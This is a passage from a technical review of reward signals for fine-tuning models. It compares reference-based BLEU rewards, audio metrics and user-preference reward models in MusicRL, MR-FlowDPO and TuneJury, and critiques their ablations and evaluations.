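The evidence that better references produce better models is mixed. When Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts with references from different sources, the original Tülu 3 answers led to the highest score, 45.3. Using five references per prompt gave 44.2, o4-mini's answers 42.9 and Claude's 42.4. References from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far weaker model than Claude, were nearly as useful, at 41.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gave 34.6, hardly better than no training.

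Gemini's result is probably due to the length of its answers, which averaged about 670 tokens. The policy could write at most 512 tokens during training, so even its longest possible answer would typically have incurred a brevity penalty of around 0.73. In the Chatbot Arena test, BLEU also agreed less with users when the reference and the answers differed more in length. Across the five source models, the correlation between a reference's agreement with users and the quality of the trained model was 0.34. The paper calls this moderately strong, but with only five data points it is hard to distinguish from zero.

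Reference quality had a mixed effect in the newer experiment as well. Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3's reference answers with those of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, and repeated the run in which Llama judged its own answers with a reference. Llama's AlpacaEval score dropped from 73.1 to 44.4, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 58.7 to 58.3.

Human-written references can be poor too. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated the reference summaries for a well-known set of news articles 5.5 out of 7, and the first three sentences of each article 6.2. The references were highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline, and some contained facts missing from the article.

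Strong references may also convey human preferences indirectly. Developers commonly tune chatbots such as Claude and GPT-4o on preference data, which affects the length, layout, tone and choice of facts in their answers. A policy rewarded for reusing phrases from those answers picks up some of the same traits without a reward model. If so, training with BLEU partly copies preferences already collected for other models. That would help explain why BLEU and the reward model did about equally well, and why combining them brought no improvement.

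The existing experiments don't settle whether references need to come from a preference-tuned model. The Tülu 3 references did best, and people wrote nearly half of them, which suggests that preference-tuned references aren't essential. But Chang and colleagues never trained on the human-written references alone. A clean ablation would compare references of similar length and accuracy from three sources: people, a preference-tuned model, and a model trained only to imitate human examples.

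The reward model in that study also reflected human taste only in part. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes the training data for this family of reward models, about 80,000 preference pairs. HelpSteer2, one component with human labels, supplies 7,221 of them, or 9%, while language models generated four other collections entirely. Both of the Maryland team's rewards therefore contained some human judgement and a good deal of other models' output, and the team collected no new human preferences to train either one.

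## MusicRL: audio metrics, listeners' choices, and both in sequence

Music has no reference answer for a model to copy, and listeners disagree about it more than readers disagree about summaries. In *MusicRL* (2024), Cideron, Girgin and colleagues at Google DeepMind made three fine-tuned versions of a text-to-music model. They tuned one on two automatic metrics, one on a reward model trained on users' choices, and one on the metrics and then the reward model. Raters compared the three versions with one another and with the untuned model.

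The version trained on both audio metrics and listeners' choices did best. The researchers concluded that the two signals are complementary. From a second analysis, they also concluded that people's preferences in music depend on more than text match and sound quality. The first conclusion is fairly well supported, but the second is less so because of how Google collected the choices.

### MusicLM, the starting model

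MusicLM works much like a language model, but its tokens represent sound. Given a description such as "a funky disco song with a bass player", it predicts a long series of tokens one at a time. "Semantic" tokens encode the long-term structure of the piece, and "acoustic" tokens encode the detail of the sound. MusicRL fine-tuned the stage that produces the semantic tokens and the coarser acoustic ones, because that stage contributes most to text match, sound quality and appeal. A separate model, which was not fine-tuned, adds the finer detail.

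The fine-tuning used only prompts, with no recordings. LaMDA, an earlier Google language model, wrote about 4 million of them as sentences describing 150,000 popular songs. The rest were about 59,000 sentences and tags from MusicCaps, a set of music captions, and 300,000 prompts that users had typed. The policy generated a 30-second clip for each prompt, and a reward function scored the clip as a whole.

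### Three rewards

The reward for text match comes from a network with two halves, one that turns text into a vector and one that turns audio into a vector in the same space. *MuLan* (2022) trained it on 44 million recordings, about 370,000 hours, with loosely related text for each. Training moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together. The reward is the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the clip's, which can range from −1 to 1. Because the network was trained on 10-second clips, *MusicRL* scored each generated clip in three segments and averaged the scores.

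MusicLM also uses MuLan to embed its text prompts, as *MusicLM* (2023) describes. The same network therefore both conditions the generator and scores its output. If MuLan embeds a phrase incorrectly, the generator produces the wrong music and the reward reinforces the error.

The second reward estimates sound quality, meaning whether a clip sounds professionally recorded or has audible faults. Cideron and colleagues gathered 5,000 clips, some made by people and some by MusicLM, and had three raters score each from 1 to 5. They told the raters to judge only the sound, not the music. They then trained a network to predict the average rating. The network scores the first and last 20 seconds of a 30-second clip, so the middle ten seconds count twice.

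For the third reward, Google needed a large number of listeners. In May 2023 it opened MusicLM to people who signed up for AI Test Kitchen, its site for trying experimental products. Yim and Manickavasagam (2023), in *Turn ideas into music with MusicLM*, told users that each prompt would produce two versions and that they could give a trophy to the one they preferred. Users got no guidance on what to listen for and didn't have to choose. The MusicRL team kept only choices by users who had played both 20-second clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

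MusicRL trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 285,000 pairs of clips that users had compared, and held back another 15,000 pairs for testing. The model takes the prompt and a clip's audio tokens and returns a score. Training ran for 10,000 batches of 32 pairs, a little more than one pass through the data. The reward model had to start from MusicLM's weights, because a version trained from scratch predicted users' choices no better than chance.

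Two of the three rewards are thus based on people's judgements, since the quality estimator, like BLEURT, is an automatic metric fitted to human ratings. In effect, MusicRL compares a learned measure of text match and ratings of how clean the audio sounds with answers to the much broader question of which music listeners like.

### Rescaling and the training objective

For the version trained on both metrics, called MusicRL-R, the reward is a linear combination of the MuLan score and the quality score. In early experiments the combination worked best with both on the same scale, so the team mapped quality from the range 1 to 5 onto 0 to 1:

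$$q' = \frac{q-1}{4}$$

During training, average quality rose from 3.5 to 4.4 and the MuLan score, which measures text match, from 0.58 to 0.71. The gain in quality is seven times the gain in text match on the original scales (0.9 against 0.13) and 1.7 times after rescaling (0.225 against 0.13). The rescaled scores are still only roughly comparable, and the paper gives neither the weights nor the spread of each score between clips for the same prompt, so the relative influence of quality and text match is unknown.

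The algorithm is REINFORCE with a learned baseline and a KL penalty. Because each reward applies to the whole clip, the objective can be written with a single score $R$:

$$J(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(R - V_\phi(s_t)\big)\;-\;\alpha \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{0}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

$a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ the tokens before it, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model. (The paper's formula leaves out the probability weights that a KL divergence needs, presumably by oversight.) $V_\phi$ is a second network that predicts the final score from the tokens so far, and $R - V_\phi$ is the advantage. If the network predicts 0.70 just before a token and the finished clip scores 0.78, that token gets an advantage of +0.08 and becomes more likely.

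Cideron and colleagues set the constant $\alpha$, which controls the strength of the penalty, to 0.001, so each unit of KL divergence lowers the reward by about 0.001. Their plots extend to a divergence of about 60, where the penalty would be 0.06 if the plotted figure covers a whole clip, as the objective does. That is noticeable for a policy whose metrics rise by 0.13 and 0.225, but almost nothing next to the preference score's rise of about 3 points in training. All versions used the same settings, so the penalty restrained the preference-trained version far less than the others.

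### How each reward affected the other scores

The team tracked all three scores in every run, including the scores that the run did not reward:

| Reward used in training | Quality (1 to 5) | MuLan score | User-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MusicLM) | 3.5 | 0.58 | −1.5 |
| Quality only | 4.6 | 0.61 | slightly higher, then falling |
| MuLan only | 4.1 | 0.71 | slightly higher |
| Quality and MuLan (MusicRL-R) | 4.4 | 0.71 | slightly higher |
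| User preference only (MusicRL-U) | about 4.0 | 0.55 | above 1.5 |

There is little trade-off between the two metrics. Training on both reached the same MuLan score as training on MuLan alone, and scored only 0.2 points lower on quality than training on quality alone. Training on MuLan alone also produced more than half the quality gain of training on quality directly. One possible reason is that MuLan was trained on real recordings, so it may give clips with many audible faults a lower match to any description of music.

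Training on user preference raised the quality score by half a point, although nobody had asked users about sound quality, and slightly lowered the MuLan score. When that run continued past the point of over-optimisation, the MuLan score fell drastically. Training on quality alone also led to over-optimisation, and after 10,000 steps the clips' scores from the preference model began to fall.

All the figures in the table come from the reward functions, so they mainly confirm that the optimisation worked. A quality score of 4.6 is a prediction by a network trained on 5,000 clips, and fine-tuning rewarded the policy for producing sounds that the network overrates. The off-diagonal entries are better evidence, since they score a policy on a reward it wasn't trained to raise. For example, the rise in quality score from 3.5 to 4.0 under preference training can't come from exploiting the quality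 estimator.

### What the raters preferred

For the human evaluation, the team wrote 101 prompts in genres from Gregorian chant to trap. Raters had at least six years' experience of listening to varied styles. They heard two clips that different models had made from the same prompt and scored each from 1 to 5, considering text match, sound quality and overall appeal. Three raters judged each pair of clips, giving 303 ratings for each pair of models.

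| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| MusicRL-R (metrics) over MusicLM | 83% |
| MusicRL-U (user preference) over MusicLM | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU (metrics, then user preference) over MusicLM | 87% |
| MusicRL-RU over MusicRL-R | 66% |
| MusicRL-RU over MusicRL-U | 62% |

Win rates leave out ties, which made up 27% of ratings over all six pairings. MusicRL-R won 65% of its ratings against MusicLM, tied 22% and lost 13%. In the sixth pairing, the metric-trained and preference-trained versions were about even.

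MusicRL-RU beat both single-signal versions, as expected if the signals are complementary. It also had the highest average score, at 3.82, compared with 3.54 for both MusicRL-R and MusicRL-U and 3.07 for MusicLM. Each signal alone added 0.47 points. Together they added 0.75, less than the 0.94 expected if their effects simply summed, so there is some overlap. Win rates show a similar shortfall. MusicRL-RU beat MusicLM 87% of the time, compared with the 93% expected if the two signals' advantages added up on the Bradley-Terry scale. Some of the overlap is probably in sound quality, which both kinds of training improved.

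Cideron and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant. In the closest comparison, the win rate is 62%. An average comparison has about 221 ratings after ties are removed, which would give that win rate a standard error of 3.3 points if the ratings were independent. They aren't, because the same pair of clips was rated by three people. If those three always agreed, there would be only about 74 separate verdicts and the standard error would be 5.6 points, but 62% would still be about two standard errors above an even split. The result is therefore probably not due to chance in the ratings, though it could be due to chance in training, since the paper reports no repeated runs.

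### Why the preference reward came last, and briefly

MusicRL-RU began from the MusicRL-R checkpoint at 10,000 steps and trained for 1,000 more on the preference reward. The team also tried training on all three rewards at once and report that this did worse, but give no figures. They suspect that the rewards need different amounts of training, since the metrics took around 10,000 steps to optimise, while the preference reward began to over-optimise in under 2,000. If so, stopping a joint run at 2,000 steps would leave the metrics far from optimised, and continuing to 10,000 would let the policy exploit the preference model's errors for most of the run. They also thought that finishing on the preference reward might leave the model closer to what people like.

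The preference reward had several weaknesses that would make it easy to exploit. It predicted users' choices with only modest accuracy, and those choices involved clips from a different version of MusicLM than the one the team fine-tuned. In the second stage, it scored clips from MusicRL-R, whose estimated quality was around 4.4, after being trained on clips that were presumably much worse. OpenAI's reward model for summaries had lost accuracy in a similar situation.

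A simpler explanation is that the rewards were on different scales. The preference score moved by about 3 points during training and the metrics by a few tenths. In an unweighted sum of all three, the preference score would account for nearly 90% of the total gain, so the joint run would mostly be preference training. The paper does not say whether the team rescaled the preference score for that run, as they had done for quality. In the preference-only run, the score's larger scale also made the KL penalty almost irrelevant. A smaller weight on the preference score, or a stronger penalty, might have slowed over-optimisation and made a joint run workable. But either change might have achieved no more than stopping early, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

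Sequential training therefore worked here, but the reason for it may be specific to these rewards and settings. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, also used its preference rewards only in a short stage near the end of training.

### Arms that are missing

The most obvious gap is that MusicRL did not test the reverse order, with training on user preference first and the metrics afterwards. Metric training slightly raised the preference score, which suggests that a later metric stage might not have undone the gains from preference training. Preference training, however, slightly lowered the MuLan score. Without a test of the reverse order, we can't tell whether the order matters or whether training on both signals in any order would have worked as well.

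The arms also differ in length. MusicRL-R trained for 10,000 steps, MusicRL-U for 2,000 and MusicRL-RU for 11,000 in total. This is a smaller problem for the metrics than it appears, because the team ran metric training to 20,000 steps and chose the 10,000-step checkpoint after looking at the scores and listening to the clips. They evidently did not think further training helped, though no raters heard the later checkpoints. Training longer on the preference reward without other changes makes the model worse, so a fair extension would need a gentler schedule.

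A subtler difference is that the KL penalty in MusicRL-RU's second stage measured distance from MusicRL-R, while the penalty for the single-signal versions measured distance from MusicLM. MusicRL-RU could therefore move further from MusicLM in total. To rule this out as a cause of its success, one would train MusicRL-R on the metrics again, starting from its own checkpoint and measuring the penalty from there.

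Raters never heard the versions trained on MuLan alone or on quality alone, so the evaluation doesn't show whether the two metrics complement each other. The gain from the metrics may come almost entirely from cleaner sound. If so, training on the quality estimator and then on user preference would have worked as well without the MuLan reward.

The experiments also did not control for the sharpening effect that Choshen and colleagues had found in translation. A music model with a more peaked distribution might produce safer and cleaner clips whatever reward it was trained on. The team sampled from all versions at a temperature of 0.99, a randomness setting they had picked by ear for the untuned MusicLM. Sampling the untuned model at a lower temperature as well would have been an easy control to add. This objection applies mostly to the comparisons with MusicLM. It is weaker for the 66% and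 62% results, where both models had been trained with reinforcement learning, though MusicRL-RU had received more of it than either rival.

### What the preference model learned

The preference model picked the user's favourite in 60% of the 15,000 held-out pairs. To see how good that was, members of the team listened to 156 pairs from the dataset and made their own choices. They also agreed with the users 60% of the time, which is far below the agreement rates for OpenAI's summaries.

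The two figures of 60% don't quite show that the reward model had learned all there was to learn. Suppose that in each pair a share $p$ of listeners prefers the more popular clip, and let $d = 2p - 1$. Two listeners drawn at random agree with probability $(1+d^2)/2$, while a perfect predictor, which always picks the more popular clip, is right with probability $(1+d)/2$. Agreement averages 60% over pairs, so the mean of $d^2$ is 0.2. The mean of $d$ therefore lies between 0.2 and $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, and the perfect predictor's accuracy lies between 60% and 72%.

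The lower estimate of the limit assumes that all listeners agree on about a fifth of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, while the upper estimate assumes that every pair splits listeners 72 to 28. The preference model had either reached the limit or fallen up to 12 points short of it. Both estimates assume that the team and the users had similar tastes, and with only 156 comparisons the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 68%.

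Later measurements of agreement are mostly higher. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rejudged 500 pairs of clips and matched the original labels about 75% of the time, both for musicality and for fit to the prompt. The clips came from 23 systems, so the differences were presumably easier to hear. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a check closer to MusicRL's, in which two co-authors labelled 30 pairs from Music Arena, a public site where visitors vote between clips from two systems. They agreed with the visitors' votes 63% and 70% of the time, but with each other 87% of the time. Thirty pairs is very few, and co-authors may share tastes, but the gap suggests that casual votes contain a good deal of noise.

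Cideron and colleagues then tried to find out what the users had been responding to. They retrained the preference model with parts of its input removed and tested the two metrics as predictors of the same choices:

| Predictor | Share of users' choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Preference model, full input | 60% |
| Preference model without the prompt | about the same |
| Preference model hearing only 3 to 5 seconds | 56% |
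| Higher quality score | 53.3% |
| Higher MuLan score | 51.6% |

With 15,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so both metrics beat chance, but not by much. The researchers inferred that text match was not a main driver of preference. They argued that sound quality stays fairly constant within a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. Since shorter excerpts reduced accuracy, they concluded that musical elements beyond text match and sound quality also influence preference, and they call these elements musicality.

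### Does preference go beyond text match and sound quality?

The problem with the inference about text match is that a choice between two clips can only reveal a preference about something on which they differ, and both clips in a pair came from the same model and prompt. A user who asks for a jazz trio may care a great deal about getting one, but if both clips are by a jazz trio, the user will choose between them for some other reason. MusicLM makes the clips more likely to match the prompt equally well, because both start from the same MuLan representation of it. If that representation is wrong, both clips will probably be wrong in the same way.

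A figure of 53.3% for sound quality also can't show that listeners were indifferent to it, because the paper does not report how far apart the two clips typically were on either metric. If listeners cared only about quality, and a one-point advantage multiplied the odds of being chosen by $e$, the better clip would win 73% of the time with a gap of one point, but only 52.5% of the time with a gap of 0.1. At that smaller gap, even a perfect quality metric could predict no more than 52.5% of choices correctly.

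Data on clips from different systems support this reading, at least for quality. Kim and colleagues report that four predictors that use only the audio matched votes on Music Arena 67% to 74% of the time. MusicRL's quality estimator was right 53.3% of the time. The best of the four predictors also scores aesthetic qualities such as memorability, so 67% is the fairer comparison. The predictors, listeners and years all differ, but the gap is large, and greater differences between the Music Arena clips are a likely cause.

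The evidence on text match is mixed. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two clips better fitted a description, using clips from 12 systems and a set of real recordings. Text-audio similarity models of the same general kind as MuLan ranked the systems much as people did if they were trained on music. Their scores therefore track human judgements of text match when the differences are big enough, but ranking a dozen systems by their averages is far easier than judging a single pair. Kim and colleagues found that giving their reward model the prompt made no clear difference on their own test pairs, most of which compared clips from different systems, but added about two points on a separate set of Music Arena votes.

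That result also exposes a weakness in the method. Removing an input shows whether a model used it, but a model may fail to use information that listeners did use. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people cared less about text match or whether text match is harder to extract from the audio and text embeddings. MusicRL's experiment without the prompt has the same ambiguity, and the 51.6% for MuLan only partly resolves it, because MuLan's own errors also make text match look less important.

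Noise in users' choices lowers every figure in the table, because no predictor can reliably match a choice that the user would make differently on another day. But noise affects the preference model as much as the metrics, and the preference model predicted 60% of choices on the same pairs. Assuming the MuLan and quality scores have independent errors, the best mixture of the two would have predicted about 53.7%. Users' choices therefore had a predictable component that the two metrics missed, and neither noise nor the similarity of the clips can account for the difference.

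That component may be musicality in the ordinary sense, such as a better tune or a tighter rhythm, or it may be sound quality or text match that these metrics failed to measure. The quality estimator was trained on 5,000 clips that included human-made music. This would teach it to tell a good recording from a poor one, but it may be insensitive to small differences between two MusicLM clips. The preference model was trained on 285,000 pairs of the same kind it was tested on, so some of its advantage could come from the amount of training data and how closely that data matched the test.

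The experiment with short excerpts is also ambiguous. The loss of accuracy does not have to involve musical structure, because a longer excerpt gives a steadier estimate of quality and may include a fault in the sound that occurs later in the clip. With 3 to 5 seconds of audio, the preference model kept 6 of its 10 points above chance and still beat the quality estimator, which was given the whole clip. Much of what it had learned was therefore audible within a few seconds, which points to things like instruments, genre or production more than to the development of a melody.

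Quality also mattered more to users than one might infer from the 53.3% figure. Training on their choices alone raised the estimated quality by half a point, nearly half the gain from training on quality directly. A slight but consistent preference is hard to see in individual choices, but a reward model averages it over hundreds of thousands of them, and optimisation then pushes the policy in that direction.

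The survey *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) repeats the conclusion that text match and quality account for only part of preference. It also says users judged clips on quality, coherence and text match, but the MusicRL team deliberately gave them no such instructions. The conclusion could be tested directly by having listeners rate both clips in a sample of the users' pairs for text match and sound quality, then checking how well those ratings predict which clip received the trophy. Outsiders can't run this test because, as Herremans and Roy point out, Google never released the preference data.

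### Users chose, raters judged

The preference model was trained on one group's choices, and a different group evaluated the result. The choices came from users of AI Test Kitchen, who had volunteered to try a new tool. They typed their own prompts, knew what they wanted and awarded trophies by whatever standard they liked. The raters who evaluated the result were experienced listeners who heard clips for prompts they hadn't written and had instructions about what to consider. Cideron and colleagues discuss this difference as a limitation. They had wanted users' choices because raters may differ from users in country, musical taste and motive for listening.

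The instructions favoured the metric-trained version, MusicRL-R, because two of the three things raters had to consider, text match and sound quality, were the two things it had trained on. The quality estimator had also learned from raters' scores, which linked MusicRL-R indirectly to the kind of person judging it. People, not the reward models, judged the clips, but the evaluation was not wholly neutral between the two training signals.

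This strengthens the result for the preference reward. Raters chose MusicRL-RU over MusicRL-R 66% of the time, although the added stage had slightly lowered its MuLan score for text match. The model had learned something from users' choices that a different group of people also valued, even though the raters weren't instructed to give it special credit.

The contribution of the metrics is harder to interpret. Raters preferred MusicRL-RU to MusicRL-U 62% of the time, but they had been told to listen for what the metrics measure, and users might have cared less about it. By the same formula as before, adding both metrics to the preference model would raise its accuracy on users' choices only from 60% to about 60.6%, if the errors are independent. That figure again comes from pairs of similar clips, and users who don't notice a difference between two samples from one model might well notice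 one between two models. Google could have tested this by offering clips from all four versions in AI Test Kitchen and counting the trophies. The paper leaves measuring the improvement with users to future work.

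## Music generation since 2025: metrics alone and public preference data

MusicRL's preference model depended on 300,000 user choices that Google never released. Two groups have since worked without that data. A team from Meta and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem built its training pairs from automatic scores because it considered human annotation hard to scale. A second group, from several universities and Sony, pooled preference data that others had published and trained an open reward model on it. Neither group ran the full four-arm ablation, and only the Meta team asked listeners to judge its fine-tuned models.

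### Pairs built from three automatic scores

*MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes two flow-matching models, which turn random noise into music over a series of small steps. These models have no token probabilities to put into the DPO formula, so the method uses their prediction errors instead. Training lowers the error on the preferred clip relative to the rejected one, with the starting model's errors as the baseline. Three automatic scores determine which clip is preferred.

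The first was text alignment, measured with CLAP, a text-and-audio network like MuLan. The CLAP score is the cosine similarity between the clip's vector $a$ and the prompt's vector $t$, $a\cdot t/(\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert)$.

The second was production quality, which a ready-made network from Meta predicts on a scale from 1 to 10.

The third, semantic consistency, was new. The team trained an audio network called HuBERT on music, without labels, and grouped its internal features into 1,024 clusters. At each of a clip's $T$ moments, it computed how probable each cluster was and kept the highest probability. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities, $m_1$ to $m_T$:

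$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\log m_1 + \log m_2 + \dots + \log m_T}{T}$$

A clip scores well if each moment closely resembles some familiar type of musical sound. Clips with very high scores were often silence or noise, so the team had to set an upper limit on the score.

To build the pairs, the starting model generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts, which gives 2.4 million possible pairs. A winner $w$ had to beat a loser $l$ by a wide margin on one "primary" reward $s$ and by a moderate margin on both of the others, $s'$:

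$$r_s(w)-r_s(l)>\tau_s^{95},\qquad r_{s'}(w)-r_{s'}(l)>\tau_{s'}^{50}$$

Only 5% of pairs have a margin above $\tau^{95}$, and half have a margin above $\tau^{50}$. The team kept 30,000 pairs for each choice of primary reward. Because the thresholds are percentiles, the rewards' different scales don't matter, although they would if the rewards were summed. But training never includes a pair on which the rewards disagree, so the policy gets no examples of how to trade one quality for another.

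If the three rewards were independent, only 0.31% of pairs, or 7,500, would pass for each primary reward. The team had at least 30,000, so the rewards probably agree fairly often. Alternatively, the team may have run the algorithm as printed. That version compares absolute differences, so it would accept winners that are worse on a secondary reward, and about 30,000 pairs would pass even if the rewards were independent.

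### What each reward added

The ablation added the rewards one at a time and scored the results on 1,000 held-out tracks. Tempo variation is the spread of the estimated beats per minute across short windows of a clip, so a lower value means a steadier tempo.

| Rewards used | Production quality | Predicted enjoyment | CLAP score | Tempo variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.58 | 6.90 | 0.33 | 7.77 |
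| Text | 7.80 | 7.21 | 0.38 | 8.40 |
| Text and quality | 8.33 | 7.47 | 0.35 | 8.06 |
| Text, quality and consistency | 8.26 | 7.55 | 0.37 | 6.00 |

Training on text alignment alone made the rhythm less steady, and adding the consistency reward more than reversed this. No arm used the quality or consistency reward alone. Part of the rhythm gain came from writing each preferred clip's reward values into its training prompt, then asking for exceptionally high values when generating. Without this step, tempo variation fell only to 7.30. Dropping the requirement to win on the secondary rewards also weakened the result, with quality at 7.99 and tempo variation at 6.84.

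For the human evaluation, five annotators compared two clips for each of 100 prompts. The figures are wins minus losses as a percentage of all judgements, with 95% intervals:

| Comparison | Overall | Audio quality | Text match | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model against its starting model | +25 ± 12 | +12 ± 12 | +24 ± 12 | +20 ± 12 |
| Larger model against its starting model | +17 ± 10 | +43 ± 11 | +2 ± 9 | +17 ± 10 |
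| Smaller model against MusicGen | +2 ± 12 | +17 ± 10 | −3 ± 10 | +3 ± 11 |

So training on automatic scores did produce music that people preferred. But the annotators heard only the versions trained on all three rewards, so the evidence for each separate reward comes from automatic measurements, which don't always match human judgement. The smaller model's CLAP score fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28, on the full set of public prompts, while annotators found its clips a clearly better match to the text on the 100 prompts chosen from that set.

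### The human ratings inside the quality score

Ziv and colleagues describe their rewards as objective metrics and contrast them with MusicRL's human annotation, but the production-quality predictor was itself trained on human ratings. In *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 158 screened raters score about 97,000 clips of speech, sound effects and music, with three ratings per clip. This gave about 291,000 ratings of production quality, nearly as many as the choices Google collected from its users, though only a third of the ratings are for music.

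The claim therefore holds in the narrow sense that the main experiment needed no new human labels. Someone had already paid for the labels it relied on, and other projects can reuse them at no further cost. The predictor is also less dependable on generated music than on recordings. Tjandra and colleagues trained it without synthetic audio, and its scores correlated with human ratings of production quality at 0.59 on a test set of mostly generated clips. The other two rewards used no ratings or preferences, although CLAP learned from text that accompanied recordings.

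The Meta team also collected 32,000 human-labelled pairs for a comparison reported only in an appendix. DPO on these pairs gave a production quality of 7.80 and a predicted enjoyment of 7.21, compared with 7.90 and 7.11 for the same number of metric-built pairs drawn from the same pool of clips. Ziv and colleagues conclude that the human labels brought no improvement. But the measurements were all automatic, and one of these two scores had been used to choose the metric-built pairs. No listeners compared the two models, and no model was trained on both kinds of pairs.

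Other developers still use human judgement. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes building about 2,000 DPO pairs from music experts' rankings of candidate songs, because existing metrics don't capture some differences that listeners can hear.

### TuneJury: an open reward model from public labels

Kim and colleagues built TuneJury by training a small network, with 2.8 million parameters, on top of frozen audio and text networks that include CLAP. It takes a prompt and a clip and returns one score, and it learned from human judgements in four public collections:

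| Source | Pairs | Who judged | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (Grötschla and colleagues' study) | 15,600 | Crowdworkers | 67.4% of 1,560 |
| SongEval | 2,986 | Professional musicians | 90.8% of 249 |
| MusicPrefs | 2,515 | Crowdworkers | 71.8% of 206 |
| Music Arena | 699 | Visitors to the site | 80.0% of 20 |

Overall accuracy was 70.9%. The SongEval pairs are easier than the rest, because Kim and colleagues made them from individual ratings and kept only pairs of songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. Without them, accuracy was about 68%. MusicRL's preference model reached 60%, but its pairs came from a single generator and were harder to tell apart.

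TuneJury's predicted probabilities are well calibrated on held-out pairs, differing from the observed win rates by 3.4 percentage points on average. The higher-scoring clip wins 46% of the time when the two scores are almost the same, which is about chance, and 97% of the time when they are far apart. Accuracy drops as new generators appear. TuneJury's predictions matched only about 54% of Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, after its training data ends. Adding a correction for each new system, fitted on roughly 100 new comparisons, recovered about five percentage points.

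Kim and colleagues then used TuneJury to choose the best of $N$ clips from each of four existing generators, with $N$ up to 32. The selected clips' reward rose with $N$, which follows from picking the maximum of a larger group. Their CLAP scores also rose on all four generators, which is more informative, although CLAP is one of TuneJury's inputs.

The post-training experiment used expert iteration, in which a model learns from the best of its own outputs. A small generator produced 900 clips for 100 prompts, TuneJury picked the top 90, and the generator trained on those. At the highest of three learning rates, the average reward rose from −0.26 to +0.15. If TuneJury's calibration still held, a gap of that size would mean a 60% chance that the higher-scoring clip is preferred. The clips also moved away from a reference set of real music, and repeated rounds at the lowest rate eventually pushed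 the reward below its starting value. The test used the same 100 prompts as training, and no listeners judged the output.

Kim and colleagues cite rising reward alongside growing distance from real music as evidence that TuneJury carries a real preference signal. But optimising for any stable feature of the audio, such as loudness, could produce the same pattern. TuneJury's accuracy on held-out human choices is much better evidence.

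### The contest entry

Five of TuneJury's eight developers used it in a 2026 contest for models trained from scratch on a fixed set of instrumental recordings. *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. Three automatic metrics determined which six entries went on to a listening test. Two of them were the CLAP score and the concept coverage score, which is the share of requested genres, instruments and moods that an audio language model detects in the clips.

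The remaining metric, FAD-CLAP, is a Fréchet audio distance computed on CLAP's audio vectors. It summarises the generated clips by the mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$ of their vectors, does the same for a reference set of real music, and measures the gap:

$$\mathrm{FAD}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

If each vector is a single number, and the two sets have means 3 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the distance is $3^2+(2-1)^2=10$. A lower FAD is better, but it describes a whole set of clips, so it can't serve as a reward for a single clip. Developers can still use it to choose settings. How well it matches listeners' judgments depends on the network that supplies the vectors. *MuQ-Eval* (2026) cites a rank correlation of just 0.14 for one older network, while Grötschla and colleagues got their best results from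 CLAP models trained on music. In the MR-FlowDPO evaluation, the smaller model's FAD rose from 2.70 to 6.47, but people preferred the result.

In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained their entry model with each clip's TuneJury score as an extra input, so that users could ask for high-scoring music. In the expert-iteration stage, the model generated about 630 clips, and the team kept the 64 with the highest scores on an equal blend of TuneJury and CLAP. They then changed how the score entered the network. Finally, they ran a DPO-style pass on 2,000 pairs ordered by CLAP score alone.

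| Stage | FAD-CLAP | CLAP score | TuneJury reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released baseline model | 0.600 | 0.230 | −0.39 |
| Training with TuneJury scores as input | 0.468 | 0.262 | +0.03 |
| Expert iteration | 0.432 | 0.290 | +0.52 |
| New route for the score input | 0.427 | 0.283 | +0.54 |
| CLAP preference pass | 0.424 | 0.285 | +0.53 |
| Same final model, different random seed | 0.437 | 0.300 | +0.55 |

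The entrants say expert iteration was the main contributor and the effect of the CLAP pass was noise. They are clearly right about the CLAP pass in this run, since changing the random seed moved the scores several times as much. The largest drop in FAD-CLAP comes at the first step, but the baseline there is a checkpoint that other researchers trained, so the drop doesn't measure TuneJury's effect. In a separate comparison on other clips, adding the score input lowered FAD-CLAP by 0.025 to 0.040.

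### Why a chain of stages doesn't isolate a signal

A stage-by-stage table shows what each stage added to the earlier ones. If TuneJury and CLAP give high scores to mostly the same clips, the table attributes their shared gain to whichever was used first, and the other appears useless. CLAP had already supplied half of the ranking in the expert-iteration stage, so the final pass shows only that more CLAP training didn't help a model whose training had already used CLAP. The gain from expert iteration can't be attributed to TuneJury either, because that stage blended the two signals.

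The value of a stage can also depend on the model it starts from. When the entrants ran expert iteration and the CLAP pass on a version that had used the other score input from the beginning, its FAD-CLAP worsened from 0.444 to 0.470. They attributed this to training that hadn't converged cleanly.

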